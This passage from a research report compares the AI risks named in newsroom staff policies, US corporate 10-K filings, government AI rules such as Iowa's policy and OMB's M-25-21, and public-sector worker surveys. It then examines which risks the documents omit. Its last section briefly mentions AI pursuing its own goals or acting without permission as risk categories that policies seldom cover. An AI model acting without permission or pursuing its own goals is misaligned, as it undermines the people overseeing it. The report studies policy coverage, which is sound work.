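Only half of the news organizations have a rule on sensitive data, which is surprising given how much journalists depend on confidential sources. One that does, the Swiss media group Ringier, forbids staff to enter data about "journalistic sources, employees, customers or business partners" into AI systems. The others may think their general rules on protecting sources already cover chatbots. A study of AI policies alone would miss those rules.

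News organizations also have an unusual interest in copyright because AI developers train models on published articles. The Guardian commits to fair compensation for people whose work contributes to AI models. Le Parisien mentions copyright only for AI-generated images, and Ringier only for programming code.

The ten news organizations disagree most about what AI may produce. The Financial Times, Le Parisien and Süddeutsche Zeitung say that only people write their articles, while ANP and Der Spiegel allow AI to write articles under human supervision. The Financial Times and the Norwegian tabloid VG prohibit photorealistic AI images, while ANP, Le Parisien and Der Spiegel permit them. Counting the named risks would not reveal these differences, because two editors can fear the same error and set different rules for AI.

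Ten policies from each field are too few for precise comparisons. The sample also excludes 17 of the 27 universities checked, because they had no public guidelines. News organizations are not typical employers, since they publish their rules partly to reassure readers, which a manufacturer or an insurer has less reason to do.

### The Maastricht study of filings

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University provide the broadest evidence on what companies tell investors. They searched by keyword the 10-K filings of more than 7,000 US public companies for the reporting years 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mention AI in their Risk Factors section rose from 4% to 43%. Most of that growth came after 2022, when the share was about 6%. The share that mention AI anywhere in the filing rose from 13% to 51%.

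By 2024, more companies described AI as a risk than as part of their business. 26% mentioned it in the risk section but not in the business section, and only 7% did the reverse. The researchers suggest that companies may see significant risks in AI even when it is not one of their core activities. This is plausible, because criminals can use AI to attack a company that doesn't use it, and competitors can use it to win that company's customers. The researchers also mention the campaign by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against "AI washing", meaning exaggerated or misleading claims about AI. Some companies have paid fines for such claims, so lawyers have a reason to limit what the business section says about AI and to describe the risks at length.

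The team read passages from 50 companies' filings for 2024 to learn what the risks were. The sample included the ten largest technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 chosen at random from those that had just begun to mention AI as a risk but did not mention it as part of their business. The team found 444 sentences that described a risk and gave each at least one of four labels. The table shows the average number of sentences per filing that they report for each label.

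| Companies | Legal | Competitive | Societal | Reputational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ten largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 new to AI risk | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

These cannot be averages over all 50 filings. If they were, the sample would contain (20 × 8) + (10 × 17) + (20 × 9) = 510 sentences about legal risk, but it has only 444 sentences in total. Perhaps the team averaged only over filings that mention each risk, or counted some sentences twice. The order of the risks is more reliable than the numbers because it is the same in all three groups.

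Legal risks include the cost of complying with new rules, uncertainty about what those rules will require, lawsuits, and disputes over intellectual property. As competitive risks, the largest technology companies name the huge and uncertain investments they need to keep up, while others name adopting AI too slowly or losing customers to new rivals that use it.

The most common themes under the broad "societal" label were misuse by outsiders, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and breaches of privacy or security caused by a company's own use of AI. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, expects cyberattacks to become more frequent and severe as attackers adopt better tools, including AI. About 30% of companies in each of the random and technology groups mentioned discrimination or toxic content. Some subjects, including job losses and environmental harm, never came up.

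The technology companies often attribute societal risks to third parties, such as suppliers of faulty datasets or customers who misuse a model. Meta, for example, warns that it "may not have insight into, or control over," how third parties use AI technologies. The researchers object that these companies rarely acknowledge their own part in developing and releasing the systems. This objection is stronger for bias and inaccuracy, which can arise from how a developer builds a model, than for fraud, where the criminal is a third party. It is also based on the researchers' judgement of ten companies' wording, which they did not try to quantify.

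They found standard, general wording in all three groups, but again did not measure how common it was. Companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether those disclosures became more informative. Some of the growth in AI disclosure may likewise be sentences that would fit almost any company.

### Why 43% and 72% do not conflict

The Conference Board, an American business research organization, reports a much higher figure in *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*. Among companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US public companies, the share that disclose AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Fortune (2025) gives the 2024 figure as 58%.

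The two studies cover roughly the same filing season. The Maastricht team labels filings by the year they describe, so its 2024 figure comes from filings that most companies made in early 2025. The Conference Board used filings available by August 15, 2025 and labels them 2025. A reader who didn't know this might think disclosure had jumped from 43% to 72% in a year.

The main difference is the size of the companies. A rough calculation shows that the two results are compatible. If 72% of 500 large companies disclose AI risks, that is 360 companies. If 43% of 7,000 companies do, that is 3,010. The share among the other 6,500 would then be:

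(3,010 − 360) ÷ 6,500 ≈ 41%

The S&P 500 is such a small part of the total that its high rate barely changes the overall figure. Large companies have more reasons to disclose, since they operate in more countries, attract more lawsuits and can afford more lawyers. The wider group also includes investment funds, some of which may have little to disclose about AI.

The studies also define disclosure differently. The Maastricht team counted any keyword match in the Risk Factors section, while the Conference Board counted companies that flag AI as a material risk. Fortune reports that the Conference Board defined AI broadly, which would raise its count, but the Maastricht keywords were also broad, including chatbots and speech recognition. Counting mentions anywhere in a filing gives a higher figure still. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*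 (2026) found that the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI in their 10-K rose from 55 for 2019 to 444 for 2024, or about 89% of the index.

### Which risk comes first

The studies show that disclosure grew quickly, but they differ on which risk companies disclose most often. The Conference Board found that reputational risk is the most common, disclosed by 38% of S&P 500 companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. In the Maastricht team's study, reputational risk is the least common of four categories.

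Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies categorize risks. The Conference Board's reputational risks include disappointing AI projects (45 companies), mistakes by AI that customers use (42) and mishandled personal data (24). A Maastricht coder might have classified a chatbot's errors or a data leak as societal risks instead. Almost any failure can hurt a company's reputation, so the size of that category depends on whether researchers classify a risk by its cause or its consequence.

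*Their capital at risk* (Greaves, 2025), a report for the Autonomy Institute, a British research organization, found that 380 S&P 500 companies, about three in four, had added or expanded text on AI risk in the risk sections of their filings over one year. Greaves used large language models to find the changes.

| Risk | Companies that added or expanded it |
|---|---|
| Malicious people using AI | 193 |
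| Competition | 168 |
| Exposure of confidential data or intellectual property through AI | 95 |
| AI failing to deliver the expected benefits | 57 |
| Weaknesses in other companies' AI models and software | 56 |

These figures measure change, so a company that described competition from AI fully in 2024 and did not change the passage in 2025 would not appear in the second row. For a few subjects, Greaves also counted every company that raised them. The number citing AI bias rose from 70 to 146, the European Union's AI Act from 21 to 67, and deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video) from 16 to 40.

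Greaves and the Conference Board studied the same index at almost the same time, but some of their results differ widely. The Conference Board found 41 companies concerned about changing regulation, a theme that includes the AI Act, while Greaves found 67 that cite the Act alone. The Conference Board also found that 20% of companies, or about 100, named cybersecurity as a risk, roughly half the number that added or expanded text on malicious use. Perhaps the Conference Board counted each disclosure only under its main theme, whereas a language model searching for one subject also picks up passing references. The ranking of risks in filings is therefore less certain than the overall growth.

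The largest technology companies warn investors about the people who use their models, while 56 companies in the index have new warnings about the suppliers of models. Both groups have a legal reason to describe the risk as coming from the other.

Executives rank the risks differently when asked directly. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) includes a survey of 130 executives, largely from US public companies. Asked which AI risks matter most to their company, 58% chose cybersecurity and data breaches, 33% privacy and 27% legal liability. Three quarters also expect AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years, although Greaves found that companies rarely mention jobs as a risk. The survey may not represent executives in general, because the report behind it, the Conference Board's *From Principles to Practice*, describes the respondents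 as leaders in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship. Still, the survey suggests that how much a 10-K says about a risk is a poor guide to how seriously managers take it.

### Filings in late 2025 and 2026

The Conference Board's latest figure for the S&P 500, published in April 2026, is 83%. It uses data from December 2025, so it updates the 2025 count and does not cover filings from early 2026. The rise from 72% in August 2025 would mean about 55 more companies in four months. Most large companies file in the first months of the year, so late filers may not account for the whole increase. The Conference Board may also have changed what it counted.

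The evidence from 2026 is less complete. The law firm White & Case, in *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*, expected AI risk factors to grow more in that year's annual reports than they had the year before. Morrison (2026), in *AI Legal Risk Disclosure, SEC Scrutiny, and Legal Proceedings*, summarizes a study by the research company Intelligize, which found more disclosures of legal risks from AI in recent 10-Ks. Some companies now also report AI lawsuits in the separate legal proceedings section. These entries are more informative than a warning that somebody might sue because they describe disputes that already exist.

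A few companies have begun to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks, in their SEC filings. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) counts 29 that have used the term since 2023, out of the thousands that file.

AI risk disclosure has also surged since 2023 among the large European companies in the S&P Europe 350, according to The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026). *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 British annual reports published from 2020 into 2026. Mentions of AI risk first rose in 2023, then jumped in 2024. Companies at first wrote mainly about competition, and later also about cybersecurity, unreliable information and effects on the workforce.

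Only seven of the British reports mention actual harm from AI. The researchers think this almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents rather than how often incidents happen. Annual reports mostly describe possible harms, so they are weak evidence of what has actually gone wrong.

### The same risk in two documents

Ringier's AI policy and a 10-K from Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an asset manager in the Maastricht sample, both deal with unreliable AI output. Ringier warns its staff about factual errors and bias, and requires a person to oversee AI output. Blackstone tells investors that neither it nor the companies it owns can "fully validate" how AI systems turn inputs into outputs, or how accurate the results are. A journalist at Ringier can check a paragraph before publishing it, whereas an investor in Blackstone can only decide whether the uncertainty makes the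 investment less attractive.

These documents come from two very different companies, so some of the contrast will come from differences between their businesses. Comparing one company's staff policy with its 10-K would be a better test, but few companies publish both. But the same pattern appears for other risks.

| Risk | Rules and warnings for staff | Warnings to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The Guardian wants to guard against bias in models and their training data | Cognizant, a technology services company, says that testing for bias and other problems could reduce its profit margins |
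| Confidential data | Ringier forbids staff to enter data about sources, colleagues or customers | 95 S&P 500 companies added or expanded warnings that using AI could expose their data or intellectual property |
| Copyright | Le Parisien warns about infringement in AI-generated images | 24 S&P 500 companies warn of intellectual property risks, including copyright disputes and contested training data |

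In each row, the employer tells staff what to do or watch for, while the company tells investors what could cost it money. Other risks concern mainly one audience. Blackstone warns investors that the AI Act may bring "additional compliance burdens, higher administrative costs and significant penalties". Reporters and analysts can do little about those, so an employer would give them specific instructions for following the law and leave out the cost. Nine of the ten news organizations have a rule on labelling AI-generated articles, which concerns mainly staff because shareholders have little use for the details.

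Legal duty explains much of the remaining difference. An employer can leave a risk out of its staff policy because another rule already covers it, and can add it later if a problem appears. A company that leaves a significant risk out of its 10-K can face legal action. According to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), the SEC has no disclosure rules specific to AI. Each company must therefore decide which AI risks are significant enough to include.

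The full Autonomy Institute (2025) report describes the Risk Factors section as serving both to warn investors and to shield the company. Andrew Lee, a lawyer at Jones Walker, likewise calls the drafting of risk factors defensive and says companies often look at their peers' disclosures. A bank's paragraph on AI may therefore reflect other banks' filings as much as its own experience.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that liability may also discourage companies from admitting technical limitations or controversial effects of their AI. But *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that shareholders increasingly sue companies for presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. The Supreme Court had a chance to clarify the law in a case against Facebook but dismissed the appeal without deciding the question. Gibson Dunn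 recommends that companies open the risk factors section by stating that it contains management's beliefs about possible future risks and makes no factual assertions about past events. If companies follow this advice, researchers won't be able to tell from a sentence such as "our AI systems could expose customer data" whether the systems already have.

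## Which risks do government agencies name?

Government agencies mostly warn their staff about bias, unreliable output, and breaches of privacy or security. Universities and companies give similar warnings. But an agency's mistake can deprive someone of a benefit or a legal right, so some governments also set conditions for using AI in decisions about the public. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

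### Twenty-one cities and counties

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, found five trends in public policy documents from 21 US cities and counties, according to the Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government*. The documents draw on guidance from other governments, tell staff to follow existing law, prioritize reducing risks, promote openness about AI use, and call for accountability and human oversight when AI contributes to a decision.

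Bias, unreliable output, and privacy and security problems were the leading risks in 21 local government documents, according to Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control* (2025). The article gives no count for each risk, so the most common one is unclear. Fourteen of the documents make staff ultimately responsible for using AI appropriately, and at least 12 address when staff should disclose its use. The figures leave out governments without a published policy. Those in the sample also largely borrowed wording from one another, so the 21 documents do not represent 21 independent judgements about risk.

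The local rules vary in strictness. Baltimore forbids staff to use generative AI for decisions or public communications unless they check or refine what it produces. Santa Cruz County in California requires a notice on anything staff made with AI. San Jose publishes an inventory of its AI systems, including one that spots contaminants in waste, with details of the training data and how often the supplier updates the model. Employees in Lebanon, New Hampshire, can lose their jobs for breaking the AI policy.

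Bias is more prominent in these documents than in university policies, probably because governments were using algorithms to assess people long before ChatGPT. In 2016, for example, the news organization ProPublica reported racial bias in the errors of a tool that assessed criminal defendants before trial. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the AI rules of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, to a decade of research and campaigning on such harms.

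Some local policies have a similar history. In *Cities across the US are embracing AI guidelines for local government workers* (Gross, 2025), an official in Tempe, Arizona, says she began thinking about an AI framework while researching bias in machine learning, about 18 months before the city released its policy in 2023. When she began, ChatGPT did not yet exist. Boston's chief innovation officer, by contrast, describes that city's 2023 guidelines as a response to it, and says employees worry about accuracy, privacy, security and intellectual property.

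### From risk to rule in Iowa

The State of Iowa's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) shows how a government turns risks into instructions. It took effect in March 2025 and binds employees and contractors of the agencies it covers.

| Risk | What staff must do |
|---|---|
| Data exposure | Get written permission from the state's Department of Management before giving an AI tool sensitive or protected data, even to take notes at a meeting |
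| Unapproved tools | Get the department's written approval for free tools, and never use a personal account for work |
| False output | Review it, and do not use it verbatim, as the only reference or as the sole basis for a final decision |
| Unsafe code | Ask a lawyer whether to allow AI-written code, deal with its security risks, and mark where it starts and ends |
| Failure of an AI service | Keep a human alternative, and always let citizens leave a chatbot to reach a person |
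| Discrimination | Do not use AI to discriminate, and follow the relevant chapter of the state code |
| Copyright | Avoid infringement, and consult a lawyer if the state needs to protect the work |
| Misuse | Do not spread fake or misleading information, or impersonate anyone in order to deceive |

The policy's introduction names only bias, inaccuracy and intellectual property as risks. A researcher who coded only the introduction would miss data exposure, even though the policy's first prohibition covers it.

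Some of these clauses are much easier to apply than others. A programmer knows where to put the two comments that mark AI-written code, but a caseworker who reads "do not discriminate" does not learn how to recognize a biased recommendation. The ban on verbatim use is clear but too broad, because the policy also covers proofreading. Read literally, it forbids an employee to send a letter exactly as the AI corrected it, even after checking every word.

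### Risks particular to public bodies

Public records laws in the United States let people request many of the documents that officials create or receive at work. Prompts and chatbot replies may count as such documents, in which case the agency would have to keep them, find them on request and perhaps release them. Companies worry mainly that information in a chatbot will leak, but a public body may also break the law by losing it. If an official uses a personal account, the agency could be left without a copy.

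CDT found that local governments try to keep their use of AI in line with public records law. The AI policy of Bellevue, Washington, covers public records and records management, according to MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*. Iowa's AI policy has no clause on public records, but its ban on personal accounts should make records easier to keep.

Decisions about people's rights and benefits call for different rules, because checking the output is not always enough: even an accurate output can be something that a city should not produce. Tempe uses AI to recognize objects, which can help emergency workers find a particular blue car, but it does not use facial recognition. Its director of information technology told Gross that the city is very careful with anything that could deprive people of liberty or job opportunities. Smart Cities Dive reports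 that Seattle now bars AI from analysing emotions and from social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour.

Procurement is a risk because agencies buy much of their AI from companies and often cannot inspect how it works. Pitt Cyber, a research institute at the University of Pittsburgh, points out that AI is opaque even to experts, depends on its training data and can behave unpredictably. An agency that reviews only new AI purchases will also miss any free chatbots its staff use, AI features that suppliers add to existing software, and AI that contractors use in their work for the agency.

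Dependence on suppliers is also a concern in Britain. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in governing or using AI in public services there. One described local councils as "sort of at the mercy of vendors", because suppliers do not always make requested changes promptly.

Loss of public trust is harder to address with a specific rule. Unlike many companies' customers, a benefit claimant who distrusts an agency's chatbot usually can't go elsewhere. Governments mostly respond with disclosure notices, public inventories and a named person responsible. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that local government employees surveyed in summer 2026 also worried about privacy, confidentiality, bias, legal exposure and the loss of human connection. Iowa's rule that citizens can always leave a chatbot to reach a person addresses that last concern more directly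 than a disclosure notice would.

### What federal agencies told the auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 12 agencies that had reported using generative AI. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 of them rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. About 61% of the 2024 uses supported internal work, such as writing and summarizing documents. Many were still being planned or developed.

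GAO also asked officials what made generative AI difficult to use and manage.

| Challenge | Agencies (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Existing federal policies that may not account for generative AI, or may obstruct it | 10 |
| Access to technical resources, such as computing power | 8 |
| Funding | 7 |
| Hiring and training staff | 6 |
| Keeping rules on appropriate use up to date | 6 |
| Biased or false output | 5 |
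| Data security requirements that may prevent some research | 5 |

Most of these, including data security in part, are obstacles to adopting AI rather than harms that AI might cause. The Department of Defense did raise a more specific danger, that a model could combine unclassified facts from its training data and unintentionally reveal something classified. This pattern comes partly from GAO's wording, since people will naturally mention budgets and paperwork when an auditor asks about "challenges." The counts are therefore poor evidence that only five agencies worry about false output.

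Concern about data is more evident in the agencies' rules than in the interviews. All 12 agencies restrict generative AI in some way and train staff to protect federal information when using it. All but the Office of Personnel Management have specific guidelines on appropriate use.

| Agency | Rule or guidance in GAO's report |
|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Staff may use commercial tools only with publicly available information |
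| Department of Homeland Security | The same limit, alongside an October 2023 policy on approved commercial tools |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Staff may not use public web-based tools with the department's sensitive data |
| Department of Energy | A reference guide warns of false output, misinterpretation, deepfakes and infringement of intellectual property |
| Department of Defense | A July 2024 memorandum covers responsible procurement, development and deployment |

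Homeland Security staff could not put a routine draft that is neither public nor sensitive into a commercial chatbot, but the Veterans Affairs rule, as GAO describes it, would not forbid this. That rule gives staff more freedom, but they have to judge correctly what is sensitive.

The Department of Defense, the Department of the Interior and the National Science Foundation manage the risks of generative AI the same way they manage those of other AI. Defense officials said that responsible use does not always require a separate policy.

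### The 2025 federal memorandum

Agencies had these rules by July 2025, when all 12 were still working to meet new requirements from OMB. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary bureaucracy. Each agency must have a chief AI officer, and most must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The memorandum also gave agencies 270 days, until late December 2025, to write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI. The policy must include terms of use and adequate safeguards and oversight, but agencies otherwise decide its content.

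The detailed requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. A system belongs in this category if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment or other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
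- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

OMB presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who receives benefits. Agencies can document why a particular system is an exception. Software that recommends ending somebody's benefits can be high-impact even if a caseworker approves each recommendation, because human oversight does not by itself exempt a system.

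Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment, and a named official must accept the risk in writing. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and maintain human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also invite public comment and let affected people appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system.

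There are two main exceptions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Where the law allows, agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, so outsiders have some way to check whether exceptions have become routine.

A companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22, requires agencies to decide at the outset whether a purchase involves high-impact AI, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. M-25-21 recommends contracts that prevent dependence on one vendor and stop vendors from using government data without permission to improve their commercial products.

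M-25-21 also lists factors that can create or worsen risks. They include inaccurate, unreliable or discriminatory output, output that makes it easier for people to cause intentional harm, the use of AI for unsuitable tasks, and deliberate attempts to manipulate a system. The list expressly excludes risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of data that AI systems learn from or receive, although these risks are the main concern of most staff rules.

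GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) criticizes OMB's AI guidance for not specifying which privacy risks agencies should consider. A panel of 12 experts identified ten such risks, including AI identifying people in anonymous data and agencies reusing personal data for a new purpose. GAO also compared the guidance with ten of the practical challenges the experts raised, and judged that it fully addressed two and partially addressed eight.

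The omission is weak evidence that OMB considers privacy unimportant. A system's effect on privacy can make it high-impact, and federal agencies must also follow separate privacy laws. The previous memorandum did not focus on privacy either. Friedler and Selbst report, anecdotally, that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient.

### What changed from 2024

M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which OMB issued in March 2024 under the Biden administration. Friedler and Selbst compared the two texts and found more continuity than they expected.

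| Subject | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| People whom an AI-assisted decision harms | Agencies had to notify them | No such requirement |
| Opting out | Agencies had to maintain the option | Only for pilots, where possible |
| Equity | An explicit aim | No mention, but unlawful discrimination remains a risk |
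| Presumed cases | Included election systems and software that detects student cheating | Omits both |
| AI that fails the minimum requirements | Agencies must stop using it | Agencies must stop using it |
| Length | About 14,700 words | About 9,700 words |

The newer text is a third shorter, and Friedler and Selbst note that some details may have been cut just to save words. They consider the removal of notice and opt-out rights more deliberate, as part of a move from protecting individuals towards managing risk in general.

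M-25-21 drops the word "equity" but keeps some protection against bias. It lists output that discriminates on the basis of a protected characteristic as a risk, and it requires agencies to plan for the risk of unlawful discrimination.

Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum, so she has some interest in showing that it lasted. But the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a policy analyst at CDT also saw a growing consensus in the similarities. The Federation of American Scientists describes the newer version as more flexible and more dependent on the agencies. Supporters of the newer version also worried about moving too slowly. When the White House (2025) announced the policy, an official blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in AI adoption.

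### Do public employees know the guidelines?

In 2024, Britain's central government told civil servants to "never put sensitive information or personal data into" generative AI tools. It replaced that advice the same year with a generative AI framework, then published an *AI Playbook* in 2025. Both later documents set out ten principles and stress data protection.

Local councils deliver most public services. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that some council staff secretly used ChatGPT and entered confidential case notes into it. The study concentrates on services for children with special educational needs, where such notes can be extremely sensitive. One participant mentioned over a thousand ChatGPT users a month on council networks, but that figure doesn't show how many broke a rule. The seventeen interviews, many arranged through personal contacts, can show that the problem exists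 but not how common it is.

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven European Union countries. Over 70% were concerned about security and privacy, more than half thought bias could be a serious concern in their field, and 45% of generative AI users worried about its accuracy. These are much the same risks that CDT found in local policies.

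Few workers recognized the official guidelines. Only 8% of British respondents had heard of their government's generative AI framework 14 months after it came out. In the European Union, 25% knew of the AI Act. In South Africa, however, nearly half of respondents said they knew of the national AI policy framework.

These figures are less precise than they look. The share of people who claimed to know the British framework was slightly higher among Americans (9%) than among Britons, and it was nearly 30% among South Africans. Some participants probably claimed to recognize documents they had never seen, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. The participants were also volunteers from an online research panel, who may be unusually comfortable with technology.

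The survey covered all kinds of public employees, over half of whom worked in education or health. Only 21% of the British respondents worked for central government, so many may have had little reason to read a framework with "HM Government" in its title. The questions also covered national and international documents, not each employer's own rules. A nurse who had never heard of the framework might still know that her hospital forbids entering patient data into chatbots.

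Even so, more than half of all respondents said there was not enough guidance on using AI, including 65% in Britain and 55% in the United States. Frontline employees used generative AI slightly more than their colleagues but knew less about the guidelines. In the European Union, 65% of respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organization had adopted AI. Many of them were therefore probably using consumer chatbots, which an employer's contract with an approved supplier does not cover.

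## Which risks do the policies leave out?

Investor filings leave out many of the risks in the MIT taxonomy, including AI that pursues its own goals, but they often warn about misuse. Rules for students and staff are harder to judge because the main studies did not compare them with a full list of risks. A risk missing from those studies may also be missing from the policies, or the researchers may not have looked for it.

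### How to tell that a risk is missing

If no university mentioned that an AI system might act without permission, an inductive codebook would have no theme for that risk. The results would then not list it with a count of zero, so readers would not be alerted to the omission. Kaffee and colleagues concentrated on themes that organizations shared, so their tables could leave out even a risk that worried one newsroom.

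Some codebooks don't cover risks at all. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) classifies the AI policies of 281 open-source software projects, many of which accept code from outside volunteers. Its categories cover what each policy allows people to do with AI and what it requires on disclosure, accountability and human involvement. For example, 150 of the policies (53%) have a rule on disclosing AI use. But there is no category for the risks a policy names, so the results cannot show whether the projects worry about AI-written malware.

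An inductive codebook can still reveal what one kind of document omits if researchers build it from several kinds. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) took its categories from the policies of both governments and AI developers. One category, disempowering workers, came from a 2023 US executive order, and the researchers found it in none of the developers' policies. This method would miss any risk that both groups left out.

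Researchers using a fixed taxonomy can record that a risk is missing, but the reliability of that result depends on the search, the sample and what the coder counts as a mention. Studies of investor filings show how much each can matter.

### What investor filings leave out

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the MIT taxonomy to classify the societal risks in 50 companies' filings for 2024. They found no disclosures about environmental harm, job displacement, dangerous AI capabilities or multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other. They also found none about pollution of the information ecosystem, meaning AI-generated misinformation that erodes people's shared sense of what is true.

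The researchers' full breakdown has more gaps than this list suggests, with entries in only 11 of the 24 subdomains. The 13 without entries include AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, over-reliance on AI, loss of human agency, large-scale disinformation and concentration of power.

The sample is too small to show that companies in general leave these risks out. Suppose that one company in 20 mentions a particular risk. The chance that a random group of 20 companies includes none of them is:

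0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The study's main random group had 20 companies, so it could easily have missed such a risk. The other 30 companies make this less likely, but they were not a random sample of all companies.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied the same 24 subdomains to 18,229 filings from 328 companies, up to September 2026. All the companies had some connection to a recorded AI incident, so they are not typical either. Language models classified the passages, and a human coder who checked 100 of them largely agreed (kappa 0.89).

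The newer study by Allmendinger and colleagues shows that some of the gaps in the Maastricht findings probably come from the method. Since February 2016, Tesla has warned in its filings about over-reliance on AI, or unsafe use of it, in connection with driver assistance. The Maastricht sample included Tesla, but that study recorded no warnings about over-reliance, most likely because its keywords lacked the driver-assistance terms that Allmendinger and colleagues used.

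Whether companies disclose job losses as an AI risk depends on what counts as a mention. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned in February 2025 that its AI "may negatively affect human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns". Allmendinger and colleagues coded this as a risk to employment. The Maastricht team's sample included the same filing, but the team reported no disclosures about job displacement. Both decisions are defensible, but investors learn almost nothing about how AI might affect jobs from one word in a list.

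Other gaps look real. By the third quarter of 2026, 57% of the companies disclosed some kind of harm from AI, but at most 2% disclosed pollution of the information ecosystem, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, or concentration of power. The Maastricht breakdown also had no entries for these three subdomains.

Even when companies name a risk, they may give it little attention. In 2025, 41.2% of the British annual reports studied in *The AI Risk Observatory* mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% contained anything about it that the researchers considered substantive.

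### Laws and developers' rules

Documents written for other purposes show which risks an institution could have named in its AI use policy. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have mapped more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents to the MIT taxonomy, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). Most are US federal documents, and many are proposals that may never take effect.

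Hung and colleagues used 684 of the federal documents. The table gives a selection of their counts.

| Risk | Documents that mention it (of 684) | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities of AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
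| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

A language model classified these documents, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model tends to find coverage where a text merely contains language about governance. The project therefore disregards its own high count for "governance failure". Because this kind of error inflates the counts, the low ones are more believable than the high ones. The model found multi-agent risks in only nine documents, so federal lawmakers and agencies had probably written very little about them by January 2026, when the collection ends.

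Other institutions may still address risks that investor filings leave out. Dangerous capabilities, for example, are absent from the Maastricht sample but appear in 18% of the federal documents, perhaps because governments, unlike most companies, have to think about weapons and national security.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* covers AI developers' own rules as they stood in 2023 and 2024. The researchers drew 314 risk categories from 16 policies by nine developers, including OpenAI, Meta and China's DeepSeek, and from eight government policies in the European Union, the United States and China. Developers may have rewritten their policies since, and some were already changing them then. For example, OpenAI's 2024 policy dropped the earlier version's category for military use and warfare.

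The researchers left out the separate frameworks in which developers explain how dangerous capabilities affect their decisions to release a model, because they wanted to study rules that legally prohibit particular uses. Those frameworks are the documents most likely to discuss dangerous capabilities, so the results can't show that developers ignored such capabilities.

### Misuse

Investor filings do mention misuse, contrary to the claim that institutions leave it out. In the Maastricht sample, 27 of the 50 companies mentioned a single risk category that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and five mentioned fraud, scams or manipulation. Only one of the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues studied disclosed the risk of cyberattacks or weapons at the end of 2022, but 45% did by the third quarter of 2026.

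Companies seem more willing to describe misuse that harms them than misuse of their products to harm others. Allmendinger and colleagues compared filings with recorded AI incidents and found that 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation were of a risk type that the company never disclosed. Many of these resembled the deepfake scam advertisements that criminals ran on Facebook. The victims lose money, but US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

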